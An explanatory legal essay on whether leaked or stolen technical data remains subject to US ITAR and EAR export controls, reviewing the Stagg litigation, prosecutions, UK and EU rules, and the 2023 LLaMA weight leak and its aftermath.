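After the thief uploaded the file, anyone who had read about the break-in would know that the release was unauthorized, so they could not legally repost the file or send it abroad. Other people who downloaded it could legally do so until they learned this or received a notice.

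In the case of the employee's article, DDTC's view departs furthest from the wording of the definition, which lists public libraries. The file would stay under control even if the company had agreed to the article, because all four sources of authorization are in the government. A library reader would have little reason to suspect a problem, so the proposed offense would rarely apply without a notice.

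A company that made controlled data public by mistake would be responsible for an unauthorized export. It could not rely on the proposal's protection for people who pass on leaked data, because that protection covered only data that "another person" had made public. The company would have to keep treating its own copy as controlled, even while people unaware of the mistake shared theirs.

Whether the file the agency posted by mistake stays controlled depends on who in the government can approve a release. The agency received the file with a license application, and the Arms Export Control Act requires officials to withhold such information unless the Secretary of State determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The regulations assign that decision to an assistant secretary. An employee who attaches the wrong file to a web page has not made that decision, so in DDTC's view the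 file remains controlled. A reader could reply that posting on an official website looks like approval under the seventh channel. Under the 2015 proposal, a reader who believed this would commit no offense by sharing the file, at least until the government sent a notice admitting its mistake.

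## How courts have read the arms-export rules: the channel decides

Between 2015 and 2020, federal judges in New York found no basis in the ITAR for DDTC's authorization requirement. They asked whether the public could get the information through a channel the ITAR lists, such as a bookstore or a library. On that reading, a leak can end control if it makes the information available through one of those channels. The most detailed ruling also held that being on the internet does not by itself free a file from control, but an appeals court later set that judgment aside without deciding the point.

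### The slides nobody saw

Stagg, P.C. sued the State Department in October 2015. The technical examples it wanted for its talks came from bookstores and libraries, but the government had never authorized their release. The firm feared prosecution because the department had recently described its proposed authorization requirement as existing law. It said it planned to speak at a New York City Bar Association event in February 2016 and asked for a preliminary injunction to protect it while the case continued.

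In *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), Judge Shira Scheindlin refused a firm's request to suspend every approval requirement for putting privately produced, unclassified information into the public domain. She accepted that the firm could sue and that even a brief loss of free speech was a serious harm, and she wrote that the government "would be wise to note" some of the firm's arguments. But the request covered first publication as well as republication, so granting it would have let a defense contractor publish its own missile designs.

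Scheindlin would have refused a narrower order too. The firm had declined to show its material to her or to the government, although officials suspected that it was not controlled. She therefore felt she had to assume "the worst case scenario", in which someone without authority had published data on a highly sensitive weapon and the firm was repackaging it. She also worried that without licensing, anyone could republish unclassified technical data that had leaked onto the internet.

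She based her decision on the risk of a mistaken order, not on the meaning of "public domain". The decision also points to a practical problem for people who want a court's protection before they repeat leaked material, because a judge who cannot see the material may assume that it is dangerous.

### What the government would not promise

The firm appealed. At the hearing, one judge suggested that the government could end the dispute by promising not to prosecute anyone for spreading material already in the public domain. The government's lawyer would not make that promise for material that had become public without authorization. The lawyer argued that republication could increase the danger, for example if someone copied information from an obscure journal onto the internet.

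In December 2016 the Second Circuit upheld a lower court's decision not to grant an injunction in *Stagg P.C. v. United States Department of State*, mainly because the request was so broad and the firm had kept its material secret. But the judges were concerned about the government's position. Its lawyer had argued that the ITAR restricted republishing information already in the public domain, yet could not identify a provision that did so. The judges left the question open and allowed the firm to seek a narrower order.

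DDTC then added an answer about library books to the frequently asked questions on its website. It said that people do not need its approval to republish information from printed books, newspapers, journals and magazines that they can buy in a physical bookstore or at a newsstand, borrow from a public library, or receive by subscription or second-class mail.

The answer made no exception for unauthorized publications. As written, it would let a reader republish an article that an employee had published against the company's wishes. This was a substantial concession, but it covered only printed sources, and DDTC can change an answer on its website more easily than a regulation.

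The government argued that the answer had made the lawsuit unnecessary. The trial court disagreed, because the firm had not limited itself to print and also wanted to combine and modify the information it found. Meanwhile, in January 2018, the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

### The 2019 rulings

Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who had taken over the case, ruled on what the regulations mean in January 2019. She clarified her ruling that April in *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State et al* (2019), after the firm asked her to reconsider. She thought both sides had misread the regulations.

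She agreed with the firm on authorization because she found nothing in the definition that made prior government approval a general condition. Courts may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation when the regulation is ambiguous, but she considered this one clear and gave DDTC's reading no weight. The government's lawyers had not defended the authorization requirement in their latest briefs, but she addressed it because they had relied on it during the appeal.

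Failla also held that information does not leave the public domain merely because someone has combined or modified it. The firm had worried about a 2013 notice in which the State Department said that people could seldom combine public data for use with a military item without creating a data set outside the public domain.

The firm argued that anything widely available online should count as public. The judge rejected this argument and followed two earlier decisions in holding that the eight channels are a complete list. Information that is public in the ordinary sense therefore stays controlled unless it is available through one of them.

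The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Ronald J. Hoffman* (1993) concerned a rocket scientist who had helped write computer programs that predict how rocket exhaust contaminates spacecraft. A court convicted him of exporting restricted versions without a license. Hoffman argued that the Air Force had distributed the programs freely at workshops, and that "generally accessible" information was in the public domain even if it had not passed through a listed channel.

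The list then had only four channels: bookstores and newsstands, subscriptions, second-class mail and libraries. The Ninth Circuit held that information had to fit one of them. It reasoned that otherwise a separate exemption for government-approved releases, including conference papers, would have been unnecessary. There was also evidence that the Air Force had limited who received the programs. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but Failla applied its reasoning to the longer list.

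In the other decision, *Colonial Trading Corp. v. Department of the Navy* (1990), Judge Revercomb considered a spare-parts company's request under the Freedom of Information Act for technical data on the Mark 46 torpedo. A statute allowed the Defense Department to withhold such data if nobody could lawfully export them without a license. The company argued that the Navy had already made data public by giving them to bidders for spare-parts contracts.

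Revercomb found that the company had not shown the entire blueprint to be public. In a footnote, he added that releasing data to bidders might put them in the public domain "under a colloquial usage of the phrase", but the company had not identified a channel listed in the rules. Even the government's choice to release the data was not enough. The current list includes officially approved public releases, but only if distribution is unlimited.

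### Online libraries and the rest of the internet

The most important question for leaks was what counts as a library. The government argued that information available only online could not qualify. Failla thought this was plainly wrong, because a library can hold a digital collection and does not need a building. Her example was the Digital Public Library of America, which exists only online.

But she refused to treat the whole internet as a library. She accepted the government's point that almost anyone can post information online without an editor or reviewer checking whether it is sensitive. She also repeated Scheindlin's concern that a broader reading would let people republish any unclassified technical data that leaked online. Her closed list therefore achieves some of what DDTC wanted the authorization requirement to achieve.

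The argument about editors is not entirely convincing. Editors check whether an article is accurate or interesting and may not know that it contains controlled data. *The Progressive* had an editor and still wanted to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The better reason to treat the internet differently is that the regulation lists libraries and bookstores but not websites.

The firm then asked how to distinguish an online library from other websites. In April, Failla declined to give a test because nobody had raised the question earlier, and said the firm could bring a new case. She made clear that being online neither qualifies nor disqualifies a source. The definitions of a library that she had consulted emphasize organized collections and professional staff. A university's digital archive would easily fit those definitions, and an anonymous file-sharing network would not. A website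 that collects, catalogs and indexes leaked documents is harder to classify.

The judge agreed with the government that uploading technical data to the public internet is an export, so someone who does it without a license can break the law even if the data later enter the public domain. But she also concluded that anyone may post online what is already available in a library. The government had argued the opposite, using an obscure journal as its example.

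### What the appeals court decided in 2020

The firm had won most of the argument about what the rules meant, but Failla entered judgment for the government. She reasoned that the rules, correctly read, did not restrict the firm's speech and so did not violate its constitutional rights. The firm appealed again because it wanted a ruling that the licensing system itself was unconstitutional.

In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), Judge Leval wrote for three judges of the Second Circuit. They agreed that the firm needed no license to use information available from bookstores and libraries, even if the government had never authorized its release. Because the regulation was clear, the State Department's contrary statement in 2015 had "no effect". They also agreed that merely presenting several pieces of public information together does not bring any of them back under export control.

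Leval was more careful than Failla about modification. Changing the typeface or cutting unnecessary text does not change whether data counts as public. But if someone changes the technical content of data about a military item, the new version is not the version that was public, and it needs a license. The firm described its plans too vaguely to show that it intended such changes.

He also left open the government's claim that an expert who combines public data to apply them to a military item may create new technical data. Hoffman's case suggests how that could happen. Some of the programs he exported were individually public, but the government presented evidence that linking them produced a code that was not public and had capabilities of its own. An engineer who used a leaked drawing and other public sources to work out a better design could face the same argument.

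The court did not decide which internet sources qualify. The firm's complaint mentioned only information from bookstores and libraries. The firm raised internet sources later, in written declarations, and Leval held that this was too late to make the issue part of the case.

The court then ended the case without ruling on the constitutional claims. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, and this one was moot because the firm no longer faced a credible threat of prosecution for the speech it had described. The court vacated Failla's judgment, canceling its legal effect, and ordered the lawsuit dismissed. It did so because it lacked jurisdiction, not because it disagreed with her about authorization.

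The 2020 opinion still has legal force on the points it decided. It prevents the government from enforcing the licensing requirement against Stagg, P.C. for the kinds of speech in the complaint. Other people can rely on it as precedent, which binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and may persuade courts elsewhere. The judges dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the firm needed no license, and they stated expressly that they were ruling on that point. This weakens any argument the government could make that the opinion should count for little because the case was dismissed.

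Failla's other conclusions have less authority. Her judgment no longer stands, and the appeals court did not review her views on online libraries or on uploading as an export. Other judges may follow those views, or her holding that the list is complete, but they do not have to. The Second Circuit referred repeatedly to the "listed means" of publication, which fits her reading of the list, but it did not have to rule on a source outside it.

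Neither court examined a leaked document. The firm said only that the government had not authorized the release of its material, which could also be true of a book a company published willingly. The judges' reasoning also covers stolen data, because the definition has no exception for theft. Still, a court faced with a stolen missile drawing might look for a narrower reading, perhaps by asking whether a document someone slipped onto a library shelf was really "published".

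### One file, different channels

In the invented example, DDTC would keep the file under control after all four leaks. Failla's reading separates them.

| Case | Is the file still technical data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's upload | Yes | A file-sharing network is not a listed channel |
| The employee's article | No, as far as the article reveals the file's contents | Public libraries hold the journal |
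| The company's mistake | Probably | An ordinary company website is not a library |
| The agency's mistake | Probably | Nobody approved the release, and an ordinary agency website is not a library |

Once the employee's article is published, a reader can copy the information from the library's journal and send it abroad without an ITAR license. The employee may still be guilty of an unlicensed export and may owe the company damages. Any details the article left out remain controlled. This is where the courts differ most clearly from DDTC, and the 2020 opinion directly supports the result.

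The thief's upload stays under export control even if a million people download it. If a magazine sold at newsstands then printed the file, the information could enter the public domain, even though the magazine might add only a few thousand readers. The publisher could not use that change to excuse printing the file.

The outcome is less certain for the company's and the agency's mistakes because a court might accept a document collection on a website as a library. If the agency had posted the file in an organized public archive, a reader could argue that it was available at a library, without having to show that anyone had approved its release. If the file was on an ordinary web page, the reader would have to argue that an accidental posting counts as official approval.

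Readers can apply the channel rule much more easily than DDTC's, because they can check whether a library holds a journal. The drawback is that control no longer depends on how many people have the information. The ITAR may still cover a drawing that every foreign arms manufacturer has downloaded, even though it doesn't cover one in a little-read journal.

### Public availability as a criminal defense

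People accused of illegal arms exports have also argued that their data were already public, and this defense has succeeded at least once. In *United States v. Posey*, according to Export Law Blog, the trial court dismissed charges under the Arms Export Control Act because the technical data were in the public domain. But the Ninth Circuit held in 1989 that a separate law, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, did restrict such data. Other export laws can therefore still restrict information that the ITAR no longer covers.

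In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, the government must prove that the data were not in the public domain. An example is the trial of Chi Mak, an engineer at a California company that made electrical systems for Navy ships. In 2005 the authorities arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport as they prepared to fly to Hong Kong. Their luggage contained a disc with encrypted files from Mak, including a document on a project to make submarines and warships quieter.

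Before the trial, prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence that the documents were in the public domain, but he did not rule on the request. Judge Smith recounted in *USA v. Chi Mak* (2012) that the jury had to accept that the information in two of the documents was necessary for designing or making military items. But the government still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this information was not in the public domain. A document would be exempt from control only if *all* the information in it was public.

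Mak called experts and co-authors who testified that the documents were not technical data. Prosecutors replied that the most relevant patent did not disclose the information in the document on quieter ships. The jury convicted Mak, he received a sentence of more than 24 years, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Under the instruction about "all the information", a partly leaked document would remain technical data if even one controlled page were still unpublished.

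The jury instructions required jurors to acquit Mak of trying to export information to China if they had a reasonable doubt about whether it was public. Some readers took the verdict to mean that exporting public-domain data to China requires a license. Clif Burns, who had advised Mak's lawyers on this issue, rejected that interpretation on Export Law Blog, and the instructions support him.

John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control small drones with plasma devices, and gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data or equipment. He made a looser claim about public availability, telling the university's export-control officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain. She concluded that the project's data were controlled and warned him not to take them to China, but he took project documents there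 anyway.

Roth had published on plasma technology, but that did not make the project's unpublished test results public. One of the charges concerned a draft conference paper. Prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie wrote in the *Government's Trial Brief* that it contained data and diagrams from the project's weekly reports. A dean had told Roth that he needed the university's approval to present the results, which he never received. DDTC certified the draft as technical data, and an intention to publish does not put such information into the public domain.

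A jury convicted Roth on all counts. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, had to decide what makes an illegal export willful, not how to define public domain (Judge Martin, *USA v. John Roth, et al*, 2011). It held that defendants must know their conduct is unlawful, but need not know the item is on the government's list of military items. The trial judge had told the jury that people who believe in good faith that they are acting lawfully do not act willfully. The repeated warnings to Roth made such a belief hard to claim.

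Hoffman, Mak and Roth all had access to restricted data through their work. A stranger who downloads a leaked file has not had the training or warnings that come with such work, and could more plausibly claim to have believed the file was free to share. That belief would not change the file's status, but it could defeat a criminal charge. It might not prevent a civil penalty, which in 2020 could exceed $1.1 million. Leval expressed no view on whether such a penalty depends on the exporter's state of mind.

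## The Commerce Department's view that published means published

The Commerce Department's rules would lift controls on many dual-use files of a kind that stays controlled under Failla's reading of the ITAR. Information counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on, and the rules expressly include posting on an open website. BIS confirmed this in 2016, after commenters warned that people could abuse the rule. The main doubt about how the rules apply to leaks is whether a stolen file that its owner still treats as secret is available "without restrictions", which BIS has not settled.

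### The definition phrase by phrase

The definition is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of August 2026, it excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and it lists five examples after the words "such as".

In a 2016 FAQ, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "unclassified" here refers to information that officials have not classified under Executive Order 13526 or a comparable earlier or later order. A company that stamps "Confidential" on a drawing has not classified it, although the government uses the same word for its lowest classification level.

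The phrase "made available to the public" does not specify who must release the information, and the definition sets no minimum audience or time. The 2016 answers show that BIS still expects real access. A doctoral thesis is published if readers can readily get it in the university library, but not if the only copy is kept somewhere less accessible in the institution. An invitation-only conference can count if every technically qualified person may apply and the organizers choose among applicants on scientific merit. Technology revealed on a factory tour can also count as published if the company admits everyone, including its competitors, and charges no more than a fee reasonably related to its costs.

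By the same reasoning, a thief who sells a file to one foreign buyer, or shares it with the vetted members of a private forum, has not published it. The file stays subject to the EAR until someone puts it where any interested person can get it. The earlier sale would still be a violation after that.

The definition covers information that the public *has* had access to, so a file probably stays published after a website removes it. BIS has not addressed that case directly.

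The words "such as" create the biggest difference from the ITAR. Failla treated the ITAR's eight channels as a complete list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2015 proposal that its own channels are only examples. They are subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and other public collections, open conferences, certain submissions of unpublished work, and unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on public websites. A file-sharing network therefore does not have to resemble a library to qualify, and it probably does not matter whether it counts as a "site".

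The example about submissions covers work that the public cannot yet read. An author may send a manuscript to foreign editors or reviewers without a license if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. It would be odd if this also lifted controls on the same technology for everyone else before the editors had decided. BIS's answers describe the submission itself as outside the EAR, which suggests that the exclusion covers only the submission.

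The definition also has exceptions for some encryption software and for ready-to-use files for making guns, so BIS can keep published material under control by writing a rule.

### What BIS told its critics

The State and Commerce departments published their proposed definitions on the same day in June 2015, along with a side-by-side comparison. BIS wrote that harmonizing the two sets of rules did not mean making them identical, and that the departments should make the differences clear where their concerns differed. The Commerce Department's draft had no equivalent of the State Department's authorization requirement.

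The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received thirty comments objecting to the State Department's requirement. In the preamble to its 2016 rule, BIS replied that these comments concerned the ITAR and that its own definition of "published" had no corresponding provision. Since BIS knew what the State Department had proposed and why people opposed it, the omission was almost certainly deliberate.

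Other commenters thought the Commerce definition was too generous. One said it seemed to let people end control of a technology by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because a website may be obscure and the rule does not specify how long the material must stay up. A third warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". BIS answered all three in a single sentence, confirming that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. It did not add a minimum posting period or exclude obscure websites.

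The next comment, about information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, bears most directly on leaks. BIS agreed that the definition did not seem to address such cases and left them to other laws. This could mean that a thief's posting counts as publication like anyone else's, so the owner has to rely on the law of theft and trade secrets, or only that the definition leaves the question open. The first reading fits the context better, because BIS had just confirmed the rule despite warnings about abuse and could easily have added that an unauthorized posting does not count. But BIS replied in one sentence and did not name the other laws.

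BIS explained its view more fully in a 2016 answer about patents, saying that anyone can obtain a patent from the public record and pass it on, so it is "impossible to impose export controls that would restrict access to the information". That reasoning applies much better to a leaked file that thousands of people have copied than to one that appeared briefly on an obscure page, which was the point of the "loophole" comment.

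Deliberate abuse is a greater risk under the EAR than under the ITAR because posting may not be an offense. DDTC treats posting technical data as an export that needs approval. BIS, by contrast, told a researcher who planned to publish in a foreign journal that the EAR do not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction in question". The researcher was publishing his or her own results, but the reason applies more widely. An engineer who could not get a license to send a design to one foreign customer might be able to post it for the whole world without breaking the EAR.

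Companies have a strong motive not to publish controlled technology. The British government observes in *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) that exporters are unlikely to put it on open websites where competitors can read it. That motive does not restrain a thief or an employee with a grievance.

The Commerce Department also can't defend its approach by saying that it covers only civilian technology, because the export-control reforms of the 2010s moved many types of military items from the ITAR to the EAR. One of the 2016 answers gives the example of a switch specially designed for a military aircraft, which now falls under the EAR. If the drawings for such a part had leaked before the transfer, DDTC would have said that they remained under control, but if they leaked today, they would probably count as published under the EAR.

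### Publishing in breach of an agreement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to discussing a leak by an insider in an answer about government-funded scientists. Someone invited to speak at an international conference asked whether federal funding would change the rules. BIS said no. The scientist could export the papers "even if the release of the paper violates any agreements" with the government sponsor, although the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would not excuse the breach.

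Another answer seems to contradict this one. It lists research that does not qualify as fundamental research, a separate category that the EAR also exclude. The list includes government-funded results that researchers communicated in violation of a security review requirement. Those results become subject to the EAR. In another example, the Defense Department has ninety days to review papers and must approve any foreign nationals on the project. Researchers who break those terms and export their results as "fundamental research" risk penalties under the EAR, including criminal ones.

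The answers are consistent if the two exclusions work separately. The exclusion for fundamental research covers unpublished results because the researchers are free to publish them. Researchers who have accepted restrictions on publication cannot use it until they have satisfied those restrictions. The exclusion for published technology does not depend on whether the researchers were free to publish.

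Suppose a physicist agrees to a security review of her results but skips it. If she then emails the results to a colleague in Vietnam, she may need a license, because they are unpublished and no longer count as fundamental research. If she presents them at an open conference, she can rely on the exclusion for published technology, though the government may still punish her for breaking the agreement.

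Two more of the 2016 answers support this reading. BIS told a researcher at a government laboratory that results the laboratory had not cleared would need a license or an exception, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public". It also wrote that the EAR are not the means of enforcing security controls researchers have agreed to, and do not restrict their ability to publish.

Some doubt remains, because the answer about skipped reviews refers to results that researchers have "communicated" and does not distinguish an email from a journal article. A prosecutor could argue that the contents of an article published without the required review remain controlled. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the answer about conference papers. But BIS can revise these website answers more easily than a regulation, and they concern scientists who release their own work rather than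 strangers who steal it.

### Is a stolen file available "without restrictions"?

Suppose a company marks every page of a manufacturing file "Confidential, do not distribute", and a thief uploads it. Anyone can download the file, but the company has forbidden further distribution and may have legal rights to prevent it.

The argument for continued control rests on a difference between trade-secret rights and the rights BIS disregards. BIS has said that copyright is not a relevant restriction, and neither are generic property rights in the physical medium, such as a library's ownership of its books. Copyright prevents people from copying the company's drawings but leaves them free to describe the process in their own words. Trade-secret law protects the information itself, and can make it unlawful for someone who knows about the theft to disclose the process in any form. BIS could therefore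 ignore copyright and still treat trade-secret rights as a restriction on further dissemination. It does consider what recipients may do with information, since it holds that a conference is not open if the organizers forbid attendees to take notes.

The argument against control is that the phrase describes the terms on which the public received the information. Conference organizers impose their ban on everyone who attends, but a thief imposes no terms on the people who download the file, and those people have promised the company nothing. The marking on each page is an instruction to the company's own staff and business partners.

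The rule's history also favors this reading. Under the previous version, the test was whether technology was "generally accessible to the interested public in any form", which did not obviously depend on the owner's wishes. BIS presented the new wording as having the same scope. BIS's answer about conference papers supports this reading too, because a scientist's agreement with a sponsor did not prevent the papers from becoming free to export. If a claim of confidentiality were enough to keep a file under control, BIS could have told the commenter who asked about rightful owners that stolen technology is not published.

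Continued control would also be awkward to apply. Someone who has no reason to suspect a theft is generally not liable for using a trade secret, and the owner's rights weaken as the information becomes widely known. The restriction would therefore bind only some recipients and might disappear over time, but the definition gives the technology the same status for everyone, whatever they know.

The case for treating a file as published is stronger when the file is widely available, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not settled the point. Neither the rulemaking nor the 2016 answers discuss confidentiality markings. Anyone unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under its current rules nobody may rely on such an opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

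The answer would affect more than exports. General Prohibition 10 bars people from servicing an item subject to the EAR when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a stolen file stayed under control, an American company that knew the file had been illegally exported might commit an offense by working with it in the United States. If the file is published, the prohibition does not apply.

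### What publication does not end

Publication takes the technology outside the EAR, but it does not excuse what people did to obtain it. A thief who broke into a company's systems can still be prosecuted for unauthorized access and trade secret theft. A foreign hacker may also have violated the EAR by obtaining the technology, even before uploading anything. Under the current rules, anyone who causes a release of controlled technology, even to themselves, needs the same authorization that an export to the recipient would require.

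In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that this rule makes the hacker responsible, not the unwitting victim. The hacker need not know the technology was controlled. The company would be liable if it conspired with the hacker or stored the technology knowing the hacker would take it without a required license. It could also be liable for handing over a password it knew would lead to an unauthorized release.

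An employee who published the company's file can be sued for breach of contract and for disclosing a trade secret. A recipient who knew the file was stolen may also face a trade-secret claim, although the company would find it harder to win once the information was common knowledge. None of these claims depends on whether the file is subject to the EAR.

The Treasury's sanctions are also separate. They generally exempt information that already exists in finished form, so an American may often send a published article to someone in a sanctioned country. The exemption does not cover new technical work for a sanctioned customer.

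The EAR still restrict some activities involving technology they no longer control. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts activities of "U.S. persons", wherever they are, that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons, as well as certain work for foreign military intelligence. An American engineer who finds a leaked design for a pump can send it to a friend abroad without an EAR license, but may need one to help a foreign missile program use it.

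These limits are much narrower than the ITAR's control of defense services. Apart from them and General Prohibition 10, the EAR do not control services as such. An American consultant can usually help a foreign manufacturer use a published dual-use design, as long as the consultant does not reveal other technology that is still controlled. That condition matters because leaks are often incomplete. A published drawing may show the shape of a part without the heat treatment that makes the part strong enough, and the company's unpublished instructions for it would stay under the EAR.

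The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2016 answers that changing the design of an existing item creates a new item with its own technology. An engineer who improves a leaked design and keeps the result private may therefore need a license to export the improvement, even though the original is published.

### The same phrase in Europe and Britain

BIS's definition closely matches the wording used by four international groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) puts the four groups' controls into EU law. All four exempt technology "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. The shared wording does not mention the owner's permission,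 so a stolen file raises the same doubt in Europe as in the United States.

Britain's Export Control Order of 2008 defines "in the public domain" as "available without restriction upon further dissemination", ignoring only restrictions that arise "solely from copyright". The Export Control Organisation, then the licensing office, quoted this definition in its *Guidance on Export Control Legislation for academics and researchers in the UK* (2010). It added that material put in the public domain in breach of a statutory prohibition, such as classified material, was unlikely to meet the definition.

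The later guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, is firmer. It lists such material as technology that is not in the public domain, though the reason it gives is still that the material is "unlikely" to be free of further restriction. British officials have thus concluded from nearly the same wording BIS uses that some leaks do not end control.

How many leaks this covers depends on what counts as a statutory prohibition. An official who leaks a classified document breaks the Official Secrets Act. An employee who publishes a company's design may break only a contract, and the guidance does not mention contracts. A hacker commits a crime by breaking in, but it is less clear that computer misuse law also prohibits publishing the material afterwards.

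If export-control law itself counted as the prohibition, the exemption would be circular, because controlled technology could become public only if its publisher already had permission. The *Export Control Act 2002* weighs against that reading because it bars ministers from making orders that regulate the release of information to the general public, or the communication of information that is already generally available, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than needed.

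Universities have drawn different conclusions. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* advises researchers that publishing a paper with no restriction other than copyright is not a controlled act. Imperial College London's *Decontrols & Exemptions from Export Controls* limits the exemption to dual-use technology that someone has "lawfully" made public, and warns that publishing to get around the controls might be a crime. The definition Imperial quotes does not include the word "lawfully". Both universities are advising their own staff, and a court could disagree with either.

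Britain is also stricter before publication. Under *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, anyone who shares controlled technology abroad before publication needs a license, even for peer review. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reported that officials clarified this point in their guidance for academics in August 2024. The requirement lapses once the research is published, according to *Export controls applying to academic research*. An employee in Britain could therefore commit an offense by submitting a controlled manuscript to a foreign journal without a license, whereas the EAR exclude such submissions.

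British and EU rules have also gone further than the EAR by applying some controls aimed at weapons of mass destruction even to information in the public domain, as the Export Control Organisation explained in 2010. A British exporter who knew that freely available software was going to a foreign weapons program needed a license to send it. The EAR address a similar case by restricting what Americans may do for such a program, but they do not control the published software itself.

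### The four leaks under the Commerce rules

In the invented example, the file now contains unclassified dual-use technology. The British column applies the official guidance to the same facts.

| Case | Is the file still subject to the EAR? | Would Britain still control it? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's upload | Probably not, but BIS has not settled the status of stolen confidential files | Unclear, because the statute the thief broke may prohibit only the break-in |
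| The employee's article | No, as far as the article reveals the file's contents | Probably not, if the employee broke only a contract |
| The company's mistake | No | Probably not |
| The agency's mistake | No | Possibly, if a statute prohibited the official from releasing the file |

The company's mistake shows how little the discloser's intention matters. The company never decided to publish the file, but it put the file on a website that anyone could visit, and the definition requires nothing more. Under DDTC's view of a similar military file, the company would have to keep protecting its copy, but under the EAR it can send that copy to a foreign customer without a license. The result might be different if visitors had to agree not to redistribute the file before downloading it.

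A file that the agency releases by mistake also leaves the EAR, because the definition of "published" does not depend on whether an official had authority to release it. The company may complain that the agency failed to protect its license application, but that would not put the file back under the EAR.

The employee's article counts as published once the journal reaches libraries, and it may be exempt from the EAR as soon as the employee submits it. The company can sue, but its competitors abroad can read the article, and Americans can send them more copies. Any details the employee left out remain subject to the EAR.

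Commerce's view and the courts' reading of the ITAR differ most when a thief uploads a stolen file. Under Failla's reading, a military file on a file-sharing network would stay under control. A comparable dual-use file would probably be free of control under the EAR as soon as the public could download it, even if no one had.

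## Whether controls still achieve anything after a leak

The Commerce Department has argued that export controls cannot keep people from information that anyone can obtain. The State Department's position assumes that restricting further transfers still does some good. Evidence from leaks suggests the effect of continued control depends on the kind of information. Takedowns did not stop determined people from copying leaked AI files, but legal risk made some well-known institutions more careful. Continued control achieves least when the leaked file is complete and ready to run.

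### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. The models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The license barred commercial use, and Meta said it chose these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

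A week later, on March 3, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, The Verge reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who use a torrent download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described downloading the leaked model in an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023). The torrent would have taken more than sixteen hours, but among the partly downloaded files he found the link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded the model directly from Meta's servers and was experimenting with it within about half an hour. He told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

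Presser then spent ninety minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service that did not charge for downloads. More than 140,000 people viewed his announcement, and he assumed, without a count, that thousands of them had downloaded the model. He believed that the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person from the link.

Meta also sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had cautioned users against uploading the weights. In a copyright notice dated March 20, seventeen days after the weights became public, a contractor for Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove Presser's download project. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, made up of the project and all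 the copies other users had made of it.

By mid-March 2023, people were running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Simon Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) describes llama.cpp, a program that Georgi Gerganov released on March 10. It stored each parameter less precisely, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. Willison had run both on his laptop by the next morning. On March 12 another developer got LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and on March 13 someone ran it on a phone. Both devices took ten seconds or more to produce each word or part of a word, which was far too slow to be useful.

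The same month, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions. Presser had expected independent researchers to need a year or two to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT. Alpaca was not as good as ChatGPT, but it showed that others could adapt LLaMA much faster than that.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it.

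The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but argued that a company can update a centralized model when people abuse it, whereas criminals will always have access to a model that the public has downloaded. They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and asked the company how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak and what it had done since. Some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

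The letter contained little evidence of serious harm. The senators' main example of the leaked model's use was automated conversation on the dating app Tinder, and they wrote that the full scope of possible abuse was not yet known. In March, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written that there seemed to be no documented cases of the malicious uses of language models that others had long predicted. That does not prove that LLaMA was harmless, since spammers have no reason to reveal which model they used.

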